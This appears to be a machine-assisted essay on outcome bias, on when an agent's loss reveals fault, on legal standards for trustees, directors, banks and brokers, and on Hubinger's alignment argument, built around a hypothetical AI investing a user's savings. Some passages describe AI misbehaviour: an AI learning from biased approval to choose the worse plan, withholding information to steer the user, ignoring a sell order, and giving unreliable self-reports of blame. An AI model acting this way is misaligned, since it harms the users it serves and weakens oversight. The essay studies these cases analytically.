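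Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, made the agent's effort visible. The principal won $6 if a die landed on a winning number. She started with one winning number, and the agent could spend his own money to buy her up to four more. She always saw how many he had bought, and could then take up to $4 from him, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken. Principals who also saw the roll took about $1.50 on average after a loss and $0.50 after a win. They punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. When principals decided before seeing the roll, their punishments were twice as responsive to effort.

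Third parties with no stake in the result punished agents for bad luck as heavily as principals did. Principals could have avoided the bias by not looking at the roll before deciding on a punishment, but nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% were willing to pay to look. Agents understood the bias better. When they controlled whether the principal saw the roll before deciding on the punishment, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal a win as a loss.

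Principals who punish bad luck can get less effort from their best agents. Brownback and Kuhn found that taking a dollar from an agent who had bought all four numbers made him buy fewer in the next round, while taking a dollar from one who had bought fewer than four made him buy slightly more.

### An agent who did as he was told

In those experiments, the principal never told the agent what to do. A Heidelberg experiment with 324 people came closer to Ana's case. Clients asked for one of five strategies, ranging from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and an adviser then decided how much of €10 to put into a risky asset. Each client saw her chosen strategy again, with the amount invested and the result, and then rated the adviser's decision.

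Clients were more satisfied with advisers who disregarded their request and won by luck (an average of 1.1, where zero is neutral) than with advisers who followed it and lost by bad luck (0.6). Among advisers who lost, clients were still more satisfied with those who had followed the request than with those who had disregarded it, who averaged −0.2.

Ana's order was much more precise than "growth", a label that client and adviser could honestly interpret differently. An AI that carried out her exact plan after she had heard the odds might get more credit for doing so. On the other hand, Ana lost $80,000, while these clients risked €10. It is also unclear whether people treat an unlucky AI as they treat an unlucky person.

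Even if the AI explains the gamble carefully beforehand, Ana may still be angry with it if the result is bad. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* reports that people reacted more strongly to bad outcomes when they had received advice than when they hadn't. Ana could understand that events with a 40% chance do happen and still feel worse because the AI had advised her.

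### Misremembering the odds

A bad result can also make people overestimate how likely it was. In a 1975 experiment that Baron and Hershey describe, Baruch Fischhoff told people how a story had ended and asked them what probability others who didn't know the ending would give it. Their estimates were too high. This is hindsight bias, which differs from outcome bias, though the two can occur together. Ana shows hindsight bias if she comes to believe that the plan was always more likely to fail than succeed, and outcome bias if she still accepts the 40% but thinks less of the decision because she lost.

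Hindsight seems to explain a good part of the blame that people assign outside experiments with fixed odds. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery reported in 2019 that the effect of results on moral judgments shrinks when the same people compare a lucky case with an unlucky one. In 2023, Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń found that it also shrinks when researchers control for hindsight. These findings are encouraging, because they suggest that much of the effect comes from a correctable error about probability and not from a settled belief that unlucky people deserve more blame. (Philosophers disagree about whether that belief could be right.)

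But hindsight can't fully explain the bias. People watching a fair roulette wheel don't have to guess the odds, and the principals in the die experiments knew them too. Comparing cases doesn't fully remove the bias either. Baron and Hershey's students rated both versions of each medical decision, with other cases in between, and still showed it. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller than it was.

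Ana can compare cases by imagining Marta, who ordered the same plan on the same day and won. If Ana thinks her own AI did poor work, she should ask whether she would say the same about Marta's, which gave the same odds and placed the same kinds of orders. A written note of the 60% estimate would help against hindsight bias, but she might still mark the AI down for the loss.

### How much a loss can reveal

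In the cases so far, the people judging an agent have known everything relevant about what the agent did. Baron and Hershey accept that when people lack this information, it can be reasonable to treat a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision. For example, an inquiry after a space shuttle accident is sensible because the public knows so little about how the decisions were made.

We have already seen that a loss should make Ana slightly more suspicious of the 60% figure. It can also count against the AI's execution. Suppose she trusts the figure but thinks there is a 10% chance that her AI is careless. A faithful AI's plan fails 40% of the time, but a careless one places orders late or in the wrong amounts, so its plan fails 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 customers in her position, 100 have a careless AI and 70 of them lose. The other 900 have a faithful AI and 360 of them lose. So of the 430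 who lose, 70 have a careless AI:

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.07 / 0.43 ≈ 16%

After one loss, her suspicion should rise from 10% to about 16%. It is still far more likely that she was unlucky.

Odds are easier to work with when there are several results. The initial odds that the AI is careless are 1 to 9. Each loss multiplies them by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each win multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If five customers use the same AI and all lose independently, the odds become 1.75⁵ to 9, or about 16.4 to 9. The probability that the AI is careless is about 25% after two losses, 37% after three, 51% after four and 65% after all five.

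Longer records are much more informative if the plans are independent. If 14 of 20 such plans fail, the suspicion rises to about 81%, and if only eight fail, it falls to about 0.2%. But if all the customers held the same asset and it fell, a thousand losses could be no better evidence than one, and the suspicion would stay at about 16%.

Ana's plan was so risky that a single failure could never have been strong evidence that the AI was careless. Even if a careless AI always lost, one loss would raise her suspicion only from 10% to about 22%, because a faithful AI often loses too. But if the AI had described a plan as 99% safe, and a careless AI would fail at it 70% of the time, one failure would raise her suspicion from 10% to about 89%. People are therefore right to be more suspicious when an AI fails at something that should almost always work, such as paying a bill on time.

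One loss also needn't change anyone's next decision. A new customer with $100,000 and the 10% suspicion would put her chance of success at 57% and expect to end up with about $151,000 on average. Hearing about Ana's loss should lower her estimate to about $147,000, which is still a good bet if she is risk-neutral. The more cautious Ana who needed a 59% chance of success would have refused the plan from the start, because the 10% suspicion already lowers the chance to 57%.

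### Paying by results when the work is hidden

Judging by results can also be defended even when the principal is sure that the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose Ana hires a human adviser who has to do some tedious checks. Doing them properly takes $300 worth of his time. The plan succeeds 60% of the time with the checks and 30% without them, and she can't see whether he does them.

With a flat fee, he has no financial reason to do the checks. If she pays him a bonus only when the plan succeeds, the checks raise his chance of getting it by 30 percentage points. If he is risk-neutral, the bonus must be at least $1,000 to make the checks worthwhile for him. If she offers slightly more than that, she can be confident that he does them. But if the plan fails, she must still withhold the bonus, even though she believes he did his job, because advisers would have no reason to check if they knew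 she would pay anyway.

Gurdal and colleagues think this explains the blame in their experiment. In ordinary life, people usually can't see how much effort someone puts into a decision, so they learn to reward good results and punish bad ones. They carry the habit into the laboratory, where it serves no purpose. *Why Blame?*, the University of Melbourne's summary of the research, says that when a risky venture pays $30, this typically suggests it was more promising than it first appeared, so an agent who passed it up may not have looked carefully enough.

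The model of an agent who has to research the options predicts that principals will pay the agent nothing for choosing a gamble that loses or avoiding one that wins. The reward for choosing a winning gamble, divided by the reward for avoiding a losing one, should equal the odds against the gamble, which are three for a gamble with a 25% chance of winning and one third for a gamble with a 75% chance. In the experiment, the ratio did fall as the chance of winning rose. But principals still paid an average of $4.22 and $8.32 in the two cases where the basic version of the model predicts no payment, so it describes the direction of their behaviour better than the amounts.

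Brownback and Kuhn found more direct evidence that people read too much into luck. They showed third parties how many winning numbers an agent had bought in one round and how the die had landed, then paid them for correctly guessing how many he bought on average across all his rounds. Since they could already see how many he had bought, the roll gave them no further information about him. They still guessed lower after an unlucky roll, by as much as if they had seen him buy a quarter of a standard deviation fewer numbers.

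The incentive argument doesn't fit Ana's AI well, because a bonus wouldn't motivate it. Her refusal to use it again might influence the company that built it, whose testing she also can't see. The closest thing to a bonus for the AI would be the feedback the developer uses in training, and outcome bias in that feedback could do lasting damage.

The economist Moritz Loewenfeld argues that biased principals can encourage agents to choose the option the principals like least, if that option usually pays more than the alternatives. For example, suppose one roll of a die decides what two plans pay. Plan A pays $10,000 times the number rolled. Plan B pays $5,000 more than A on rolls of one to five, but only $5,000 on a six. A is better because it pays $35,000 on average against B's $30,000, and it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount. But B pays more on five rolls out of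 six, so if customers approve whenever their plan paid more than the other would have, an AI trained on their approval will learn to choose B.

### When the result adds nothing

In 1979, the economist Bengt Holmström worked out when an agent's pay should depend on a result. Under his informativeness principle, a contract should use a result, or any other information, only if it reveals something new to the principal about what the agent did.

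In the example of the careless AI, a loss was informative because it was 1.75 times as likely with a careless AI as with a faithful one. Now suppose Ana has a complete record showing that every order went through as planned, and she knows that the 60% estimate was right. Even if the AI is careless on other days, it did this job properly, so its chance of losing was 40%, the same as a faithful AI's. The loss therefore multiplies the odds of carelessness by 0.4/0.4, or one, and learning of it should leave Ana exactly as suspicious as she was after reading the record.

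Once Ana can see the human adviser's work, she also has no reason to offer him a bonus for a good result. She can pay him for doing the checks, whatever happens to the plan. Tying his pay to the result would only make him share a risk he can't control, and he would want extra money for that. Brownback and Kuhn add that when effort is observable, paying for results weakens the incentive to work hard.

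A perfect record of the trades shows that the AI carried out the plan, but not that 60% was the right estimate. Anyone can check the odds of a fair die by counting its sides, but the odds of a business plan have to be estimated, so the result is still evidence about the estimate even when there is no doubt about the execution.

### Records that separate bad luck from bad work

To tell whether her AI was unlucky or at fault, Ana would need these records from before the result was known:

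| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The message describing the plan to her | Wrong odds, or a worst outcome left out |
| The AI's own estimate and the data behind it | Whether it told her what it had calculated, and whether the figure had any basis |
| Other plans it considered | A safer plan that it never showed her |
| Her order, including any limits | Whether it ran the plan she chose |
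| The time, size and price of each trade | Late or duplicate orders, or holding on after she had told it to sell |

The records should be stored where the AI can't alter them, and they should cover losses as well as wins. A company that publishes records only for its successful plans would be acting like the agents in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment when they revealed their lucky rolls.

People can also check an AI's estimate in a way they can't check a human adviser's. If the company has saved the exact model and the information it had, someone can give that information to many fresh copies and see how many estimate 60%. Estimates scattered between 30% and 80% would suggest that the figure Ana heard was close to a guess. If every copy gave 60%, the estimate would at least be stable, although they could all be making the same mistake.

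Asking the AI afterwards who was to blame for the loss is a poor substitute. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had 800 AI agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, play a game in pairs. Each agent chose one of nine positions, where higher positions offered more reward but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair ended up midway between the two choices and shared the result. After each of the 60 joint rounds, each agent rated its own share of the credit or blame from 0 to 1. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

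People claimed more responsibility for successes than for failures, by 0.081 on average. The AI agents did too, but by only 0.031. The bigger difference was in how they treated risk-taking. People who had taken more risk than their partner claimed extra responsibility especially after a failure, while the AI agents did so especially after a success. A person who chose three steps further towards danger than their partner took about 0.20 more of the blame for a failure and 0.13 more of the credit for a success. For an AI agent, the figures were about 0.11 and 0.15.

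These agents all ran on one older model and were given cautious or bold personalities. They also made joint choices, so none of them was carrying out an order as Ana's AI was. Still, their ratings of responsibility bore little relation to how far they adjusted to their partners. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports to oversee AI agents, but a log of the trades doesn't depend on how the AI assigns blame.

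### Why a good track record can hide a disaster

If we don't have good records of how an AI makes its estimates, we can look at how its past plans turned out instead. This works reasonably well for a plan like Ana's, which fails often enough for 20 independent results to be informative, but it works badly when failures are rare and very large.

Suppose another AI offers Ana a plan that pays her $1,000 a month but has a 0.1% chance each month of losing her whole $100,000. If that figure is right, she gains about $899 a month on average. If the true chance is 1%, she loses about $10 a month on average. In either case, she will probably receive $1,000 every month for years.

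She again starts with a 10% suspicion, this time that the true chance of disaster is 1%. After a year without one, her suspicion should fall only to about 9%, and after five years to about 6%. Five years of results therefore give her little evidence about whether the most important number in the plan is wrong by a factor of ten. If the disaster then happened, her suspicion would jump to about 39%, but only after she had lost her money.

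She would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without a disaster to be 95% confident from results alone that the monthly chance of one is no higher than 0.1%. Three thousand customers could provide that much evidence in one month, but only if their risks were independent. The events that wipe out a plan like this, such as a market crash, tend to hit every account at once, so the customers together might provide only one month's evidence.

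A company that judged AI systems by a year or two of profits would therefore tend to favour the ones that took this kind of risk, because nearly all of them would look excellent. Checking the 0.1% figure means examining how the AI arrived at it, which past crashes its data included, and how the plan would have performed in those crashes.

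## How does the law judge someone who takes risks for another?

If Ana sued over her lost $80,000, she would usually have to prove that somebody broke a duty to her and that this caused the loss. Courts generally judge the breach ex ante, by what the defendant knew and did at the time, and measure the loss ex post, by what happened to her money. An AI can't be a defendant, so she would have to sue a company or a person. The court would then look for the existing legal role that best fits what the AI did for her.

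| Role | What courts or regulators judge | On what information |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Whether each investment decision was prudent | The facts at the time of the decision |
| Company director | Whether the process was rational and in good faith | What the board could reasonably have learned |
| Broker who recommends | Whether the recommendation served the customer's interest | The customer's circumstances and the investment's risks at the time |
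| Bank or broker who only executes | Whether the customer gave the order, and whether the firm carried it out properly | The order itself |
| Doctor | Whether the patient heard about material risks and reasonable alternatives | What a reasonable patient, or this one, would want to know |

### Prudence without hindsight

A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, often with wide discretion, much like an AI told to "grow my savings". Most US states have adopted some version of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law from 1994. Under section 8, reprinted with the drafters' comments in the Maine Legislature's *L.D. 1618*, courts look at the facts and circumstances when the trustee acted, "not by hindsight". The drafters explain that trustees are not insurers and that the standard is "ex ante, not ex post." Under New Hampshire's version, the New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing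 Compliance*, trustees are responsible for their conduct and not for the return, and doing worse than a financial index is not evidence of a breach.

A trustee could still be in breach for choosing a plan like Ana's. The drafters distinguish risks that investors get paid for, such as backing a start-up with a high expected return, from risks they could have removed by diversifying. Their example of the second kind is an investor who owned only international oil companies in 1973. If a trustee could split $100,000 equally between four independent plans with Ana's odds, the average result would still be $158,000, but the chance of losing money would fall from 40% to about 18%. Putting everything into one plan would then be hard to defend even if it succeeded, although the beneficiary would have no loss to recover.

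Trustees must also sell investments that were proper when they bought them but have since become unsuitable. An ex ante standard therefore applies to each new decision, based on what the trustee should know by then.

These rules are only defaults. In the Wisconsin Legislature's version, the terms of a trust can change or remove the prudent investor rule, and a trustee is not liable to the extent that they reasonably relied on those terms. If the terms had told the trustee to carry out Ana's exact plan, the trustee would have a strong defence.

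A trustee may also hand investment decisions to someone else, who must take reasonable care to follow the terms of the delegation. The drafters add that a trustee couldn't prudently accept a contract that left the trust with no remedy for reckless mismanagement. This would be a problem for a trustee who hired an AI service under terms of use that excluded all liability.

### How much room directors get

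Courts are more lenient with company directors. In 2009, the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected claims by Citigroup shareholders that the bank's directors were to blame for its large losses on subprime mortgages, or home loans to less creditworthy borrowers. The shareholders pointed to warning signs such as falling house prices, rising foreclosures and the bankruptcies of several lenders, but the court found that these showed, at most, that the directors had made bad business decisions.

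Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. If the directors used a rational process and considered the important information reasonably available to them, a court won't ask whether their decision was right. A Delaware court observed that someone may evaluate a deal correctly and still get "unlucky". After the event, judges can't easily distinguish bad luck from a poor evaluation, partly because of hindsight bias. If directors had to pay whenever a risk went wrong, they would also avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

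The shareholders also argued that the directors had failed to monitor the risk. To succeed, the shareholders had to show bad faith, for example by proving that the directors had no reporting system or had consciously ignored the one they had. But Citigroup had a committee responsible for risk, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The court refused to infer from the size of the losses alone that the directors had neglected their duties.

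That last point applies to Ana's AI, but the leniency of the business judgment rule shouldn't extend to the company that built it. Directors have authority to decide how much risk a business takes, whereas Ana kept that decision for herself. It may also be easier to reconstruct how an AI reached its estimate, if the company saved the model and the data. And a good-faith test is hard to apply to a system when nobody knows whether it has intentions.

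### Carrying out the order

Once Ana had given her order, her AI's position was closer to a bank's. In 2018, fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000, most of their life savings, from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank shouldn't have made the payments if it had reasonable grounds to believe someone was defrauding her.

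In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Lord Leggatt (2023), writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, rejected this argument. Unless the contract provides otherwise, a bank must promptly carry out a valid instruction from a customer whose account is in credit. The bank need not consider whether the payment is wise, and it would breach its duty by refusing to make it.

The court's summary, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), describes an exception for orders that come from someone acting for the customer. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that this person is defrauding the customer, it must check before paying, because authority to make payments doesn't include authority to defraud. If a hacker took over Ana's AI and used it to empty her account, the bank's duty might depend on whether a court treated the order as Ana's own or her agent's.

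The court also left open whether Barclays should have acted faster to recover the money. Mrs Philipp reported the fraud on 27 March 2018, but the bank didn't try to recall the payments until at least 31 May. An agent that has carried out an order correctly may therefore still be at fault if it could have limited the loss afterwards.

Leggatt left it to Parliament to decide whether banks should reimburse victims of such frauds. Parliament had just passed a law requiring a reimbursement scheme, which normally split the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms but didn't cover international payments like Mrs Philipp's. Legislators can therefore shift a loss for policy reasons even when a court finds no breach.

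US rules for brokers distinguish between recommending a trade and executing one. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, a broker who recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation. The broker needs a reasonable basis for believing that the investment suits the customer's finances, need for cash and tolerance for risk. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has an older suitability rule for recommendations that the regulation doesn't cover.

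Neither rule applies when a customer thinks of a trade herself and orders it. The broker's main duty is to execute the trade properly. In *de Kwiatkowski v. Bear, Stearns* (2002), a federal appeals court overturned a jury award of more than $100 million to a currency speculator. It held that his broker had no general duty to keep advising him about the risks of positions he had chosen.

Ana's AI both described the plan and carried it out. If a court treated the description as a recommendation, giving her accurate odds might not be enough. In the version where Ana needed $90,000 for an operation the following month, the plan would probably fail a best-interest test whatever happened to the money.

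The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the more general duties. An agent must act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally use in similar circumstances, obey the principal's lawful instructions, and make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. An agent that kept Ana's investment after she told it to sell at $60,000 would breach the duty of obedience, even if it had good reasons to expect a recovery.

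### What the person needed to hear

The leading British case on telling people about risks is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). According to the Legal Action Group's case note, a doctor didn't tell a pregnant woman, Nadine Montgomery, about a 9–10% risk of a serious complication during birth. The doctor thought most women who heard about it would choose a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The complication occurred, and *A reasonable patient* (Gilmartin, 2015) reports an award of £5.25 million.

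The UK Supreme Court explained in its press summary that a doctor must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows about any material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The court added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, and that the doctor has to discuss the decision with the patient.

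Under a similar duty, an AI adviser would have to tell Ana about a 5% chance of losing everything and mention a safer plan. A rule that only required accurate figures wouldn't require it to mention the safer plan. *Montgomery* concerns medical treatment, so courts wouldn't automatically apply it to investments, but an AI could easily make the same mistake as the doctor, who withheld information to steer the patient toward the choice she thought best.

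Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who knowingly accepts a danger also generally can't claim damages when that danger injures them. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a man fell on a moving belt at a Coney Island amusement park and fractured his kneecap. New York's highest court ruled against him because falling was the obvious danger of the ride. Similarly, Ana accepted a 40% chance that her plan would fail, but not the chance that her AI would place an order twice, since that wasn't part of the gamble the AI described.

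### What Ana could recover

Courts in negligence cases usually compare the claimant's position with the one she would have been in if the defendant had met its duty. This settles which baseline to use. If Ana's AI carried out her choice faithfully, the two positions are the same, so she has nothing to claim. If it misstated the odds, the court compares her position with the one she would have been in had she heard the true odds and acted on them.

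The table assumes that the misstatements were careless, that the contract doesn't limit liability, and that the AI could have sold at $60,000.

| What went wrong | Likely damages if she ends with $20,000 | If she ends with $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| The AI said 60%, the truth was 30%, and she would have refused | $80,000 | None |
| The AI said 60%, the truth was 50%, and she would have gone ahead anyway | None | None |
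| The AI ignored her order to sell at $60,000 | $40,000 | None |

Ana's negligence claim depends on the assumption that the company was careless. If the company had tested its AI thoroughly and 60% was a reasonable estimate from the information available, the claim should fail even if a better forecaster would have said 30%. Ana might still succeed if the company had promised in her contract that the figure was correct.

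Judging the breach ex ante and the loss ex post can make a careless company pay more than its customers lost as a group. Suppose it tells 1,000 people they each have a 60% chance of success when the chance is 30%, their results are independent, and all of them would have refused had they known. About 700 people lose $80,000 each, so the company owes them $56 million in total. The other 300 gain $45 million in total and have no claim, so the customers as a group lose only $11 million.

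A court could instead charge the company $11,000 per customer, the average cost of the misstatement to each of them. But each loser would then have only $31,000, after a gamble she would have refused had she been told the truth, while each winner would receive $11,000 on top of a $150,000 gain. The usual rule compensates the losers much better. The company's total bill may also be lower in practice than it looks, because many losers will assume they were unlucky and never ask about the odds.

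### Losses outside the duty

Even if a careless statement led Ana into the plan, she may not recover everything she lost. In *Manchester Building Society (Appellant) v Grant Thornton UK LLP (Respondent)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered a case in which an accounting firm had wrongly told a small lender it could use hedge accounting. The lender relied on this advice when it bought long-term interest rate swaps, contracts meant to protect it against changes in borrowing costs. After the firm discovered its error, the lender had to restate its accounts, no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator, and paid more than £32 million to end the swaps early.

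The court asked what risk the accountants' duty was meant to guard against, and whether the loss came from that risk. The advice was meant to establish whether the lender could use hedge accounting within the capital rules, so the cost of ending the swaps fell within that risk. But the lender recovered only half because its own overly ambitious use of the strategy had contributed to the loss.

This approach builds on a 1996 case about property valuers. A digest of *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK Llp* summarises the earlier rule that a careless valuer doesn't have to pay for losses from a general fall in property values.

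Suppose Ana's AI gave her the correct odds but carelessly said the fees would be $500 when they were $5,000. She would have refused if she had known the real fees, but she agreed, and the plan failed because the market fell. Without the mistake she would still have her $100,000, but she might recover only the extra $4,500, because the AI told her the fees to let her judge the cost, not to protect her from the market. If the company had taken on the job of advising her whether to invest at all, its duty might cover more of the loss.

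Misstated odds are harder to handle. As a cross-check, judges can ask whether the claimant would have suffered the same loss if the information had been correct. This question has no definite answer here, because Ana might still have lost if the plan really had a 60% chance of success. The company could argue that she had accepted 40 of the 70 percentage points of risk, so it should pay only three-sevenths of the loss, or about $34,000.

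Ana has the better argument. She needed the odds to decide whether to risk her savings, and she lost the money in a gamble she would have refused if she had known the correct odds. In *Manchester*, the court gave more weight to the purpose of the duty than to the cross-check, which supports a claim for the full $80,000. Her damages could still fall if she contributed to the loss, perhaps by ignoring a clear warning that the estimate was unreliable.

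### When the agent is software

A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so under the general law of agency Ana's AI isn't legally an agent. That helps explain why Ana may have to honour a trade her AI makes with someone else, but it doesn't settle what the company that supplied the AI owes her.

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, which is a problem if an AI has no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose using objective standards instead, such as whether the people who designed or deployed the AI took reasonable care. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI in place of a human agent. Under this approach, the company couldn't defend a baseless 60% estimate by pointing out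 that its AI hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

Some existing rules apply to automated services. In 2017, SEC staff confirmed that robo-advisers, which manage investments automatically, owe their clients fiduciary duties when they register as investment advisers. In 2024, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. A company that sells a general-purpose AI could argue that it isn't in the business of giving investment advice, which would make these rules harder to use against it.

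A Canadian tribunal dealt with a simpler system in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, most of the judges looked at what its programmer had known up to the time of the trades. They could do this because the programs followed fixed rules. It would be much harder with an AI agent whose developers can't predict its trades.

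Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a system for AI agents that act inside their users' online accounts. Independent certifiers could check an agent's security, records and limits on its authority, and platforms would then have to admit agents that passed. Zhang and Xu say that their economic model doesn't lead to a single liability rule, but they suggest placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control each risk:

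| Party | Examples of what it would answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent's provider | Acting outside the user's authority, unsafe automation, missing logs |
| Platform | Unfairly excluding certified agents, poor basic security |
| User | Fraudulent instructions, unlawful use, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews |

No entry on the list covers a lawful gamble that the user understood and the agent carried out correctly. This is consistent with leaving the loss with Ana, because everyone on the list is held responsible for some kind of misconduct. But the list doesn't specifically mention an agent that stays within its authority and gives its user the wrong odds. This is a serious omission for AI systems that advise as well as act.

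Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places more responsibility on users. He argues from Promise Theory, which models independent agents by the commitments they make, rather than from existing law. In his view, whoever receives a service chooses whether to rely on it, so the end user has final responsibility for using the whole chain of AI services. That seems reasonable when Ana knows the odds, but she can't sensibly choose whether to rely on a 60% estimate she has no way to check.

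European product liability law may not help Ana either. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows claims for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for a purely financial loss like hers. She would have to rely on contract, negligence or financial regulation.

Zhang and Xu would require users to confirm high-risk actions separately, including irreversible money transfers. This would catch some mistakes and unauthorised orders, but it wouldn't protect someone who believes false information. Barclays, for example, telephoned Mrs Philipp before each payment, and she confirmed both.

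## Does a failed gamble refute the claim that good intent plus competence is enough?

A court can judge an agent's conduct by what was known at the time and the client's loss by what happened later, because legal rules specify which standard applies to each. Hubinger's definition of impact alignment has no such rule, so whether Ana's loss refutes his claim depends on how we fill in the definition. Under most ways of filling it in, the loss doesn't refute the claim.

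### The inference, step by step

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger draws his definitions as a diagram in which each arrow is an implication. One arrow runs from intent alignment and capability robustness, taken together, to impact alignment. Written out, the argument is:

1. The best policy for the AI's behavioural objective takes no action that we would judge to be bad. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.)
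2. The AI pursues that objective well, even in unfamiliar conditions.
3. So the AI takes no action that we would judge to be bad.

Hubinger says that a model with both properties "will actually always take aligned actions".

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because an AI can do well without always doing what the best policy would do. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions for Ana, gets 999 of them right and empties her account by mistake in the remaining one. By most standards it has done well, even though it has taken a bad action.

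One reviewer complained that the post leaves unclear what counts as "well" and what Hubinger assumes. The reviewer cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning method beats the others when we average over every possible environment. A promise to do well in unfamiliar conditions therefore needs some assumption about which conditions will come up.

We can repair the argument by reading "well" as "without taking any bad action that the best policy would avoid". The conclusion then follows, but competence means near-perfection. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) observes that Hubinger's intent alignment must be combined with capability robustness to give impact alignment. It also considers defining intent alignment by a goal the system represents internally, instead of the goal its behaviour suggests. That would require a different kind of robustness but would still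 leave open how we judge the actions.

Ana's AI did exactly what the best policy would have done, which satisfies even the strict version of step 2. So her case tests a different part of the argument.

### The best policy can lose

When results depend on chance, the best policy is normally the one with the highest expected score. If the objective of Ana's AI is to maximise her expected wealth, running the plan scores $158,000 and leaving her money alone scores $100,000. So the best policy is to run the plan, which has a 40% chance of losing her $80,000.

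A policy that could foresee the result would run the plan only when it was going to succeed. It would be worth

0.6 × $250,000 + 0.4 × $100,000 = $190,000

The extra $32,000 is the value of knowing the result in advance. She can't gain it through skill if no better estimate than 60% is possible.

Running Ana's plan wasn't a mistake in the ordinary sense, so an agent can pursue an unobjectionable goal, make no mistakes and still cause a loss. Step 1 therefore holds for Ana's AI only if causing that loss doesn't count as a bad action.

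### Four ways to judge the action

Hubinger's definition covers actions that we would judge to be "bad/problematic/dangerous/catastrophic". The reviewer found this more or less clear, but the words point in different directions. Driving home drunk is dangerous even if the driver arrives safely, whereas we usually call something catastrophic because of what it led to. The definition also doesn't specify who "we" are. Here is how Ana's case comes out on four readings, assuming that the people judging agree that the plan suited her:

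| How we judge the action | Was running the plan bad? | Is this a counterexample? |
|---|---|---|
| By what people knew at the time | No | No |
| By the outcome | Yes | Only if we don't hold the best policy to the same test |
| By what someone who knew the outcome would have done | Yes | Only if the best policy has foresight and a competent AI doesn't need it |
| By the record over many such choices | No | No |

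If we judge harm by what people knew at the time, Ana's plan was a good choice given the odds she heard, so neither the best policy's actions nor her AI's were bad. The claim still holds, but it guarantees less than it seemed to. An AI with good intent and enough competence will make good decisions for Ana, but they may still leave her with $20,000.

Many people would say Ana's AI had good intent because it was trying to help her, but that its action was bad because she lost. If we judge the intent by what the AI was trying to do and the action by its result, her case does refute the claim. But the same objection applies to any agent that acts under uncertainty, including a careful surgeon whose patient dies from a known complication. The claim would be false because agents can't foresee everything, which has little to do with alignment.

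Suppose we apply the outcome test throughout Hubinger's argument. Given the same market, the best policy would have run the same plan and lost the same $80,000, so it fails the test too. Ana's AI then isn't intent aligned in his sense, which makes step 1 false, so the case can't be a counterexample. This protects the claim from the counterexample but makes it useless, because hardly any agent that has to take risks would satisfy step 1. Refusing to act doesn't always help, since a doctor whose patient could die with or without treatment has no option that is sure to pass the test.

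**Hindsight.** Someone who knew the plan would fail would have left Ana's money alone. When she loses, this reading gives the same verdict as the outcome reading, but under it her AI would also be wrong to refuse a plan that was going to succeed. Running the plan would be wrong 40% of the time, and refusing it would be wrong 60% of the time. An AI that only wanted to avoid a bad verdict should therefore run the plan under the hindsight reading but refuse it under the outcome reading, since Ana would then keep what she has.

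Whether a failed gamble is a counterexample in hindsight depends on what information the best policy has. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that changes in the world over time complicate the standard mathematical model of decisions. Hubinger replied that those changes can be treated as part of a more abstract state of the world. If that state includes the fact that Ana's trades are about to fail, a policy with access to all of it will not place them. Her AI had access only to what was observable at the time, so it would fall short of this best policy. We would then have to call the AI incompetent for not knowing the future, or accept the case as a counterexample to a standard nobody can meet.

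Giving the imagined policy more power can also change how it pursues the same goal. Another commenter described a weak robot that tries to beat someone at chess by playing good moves, and a stronger one that works out how to drug its opponent's tea.

Suppose Ana's AI ran ten independent plans like hers, each with a fresh $100,000. It would lose money overall only if three or fewer succeeded, which has about a 5.5% chance. The record over many choices will usually match the judgment people could have made beforehand, though a good policy can still produce a bad record.

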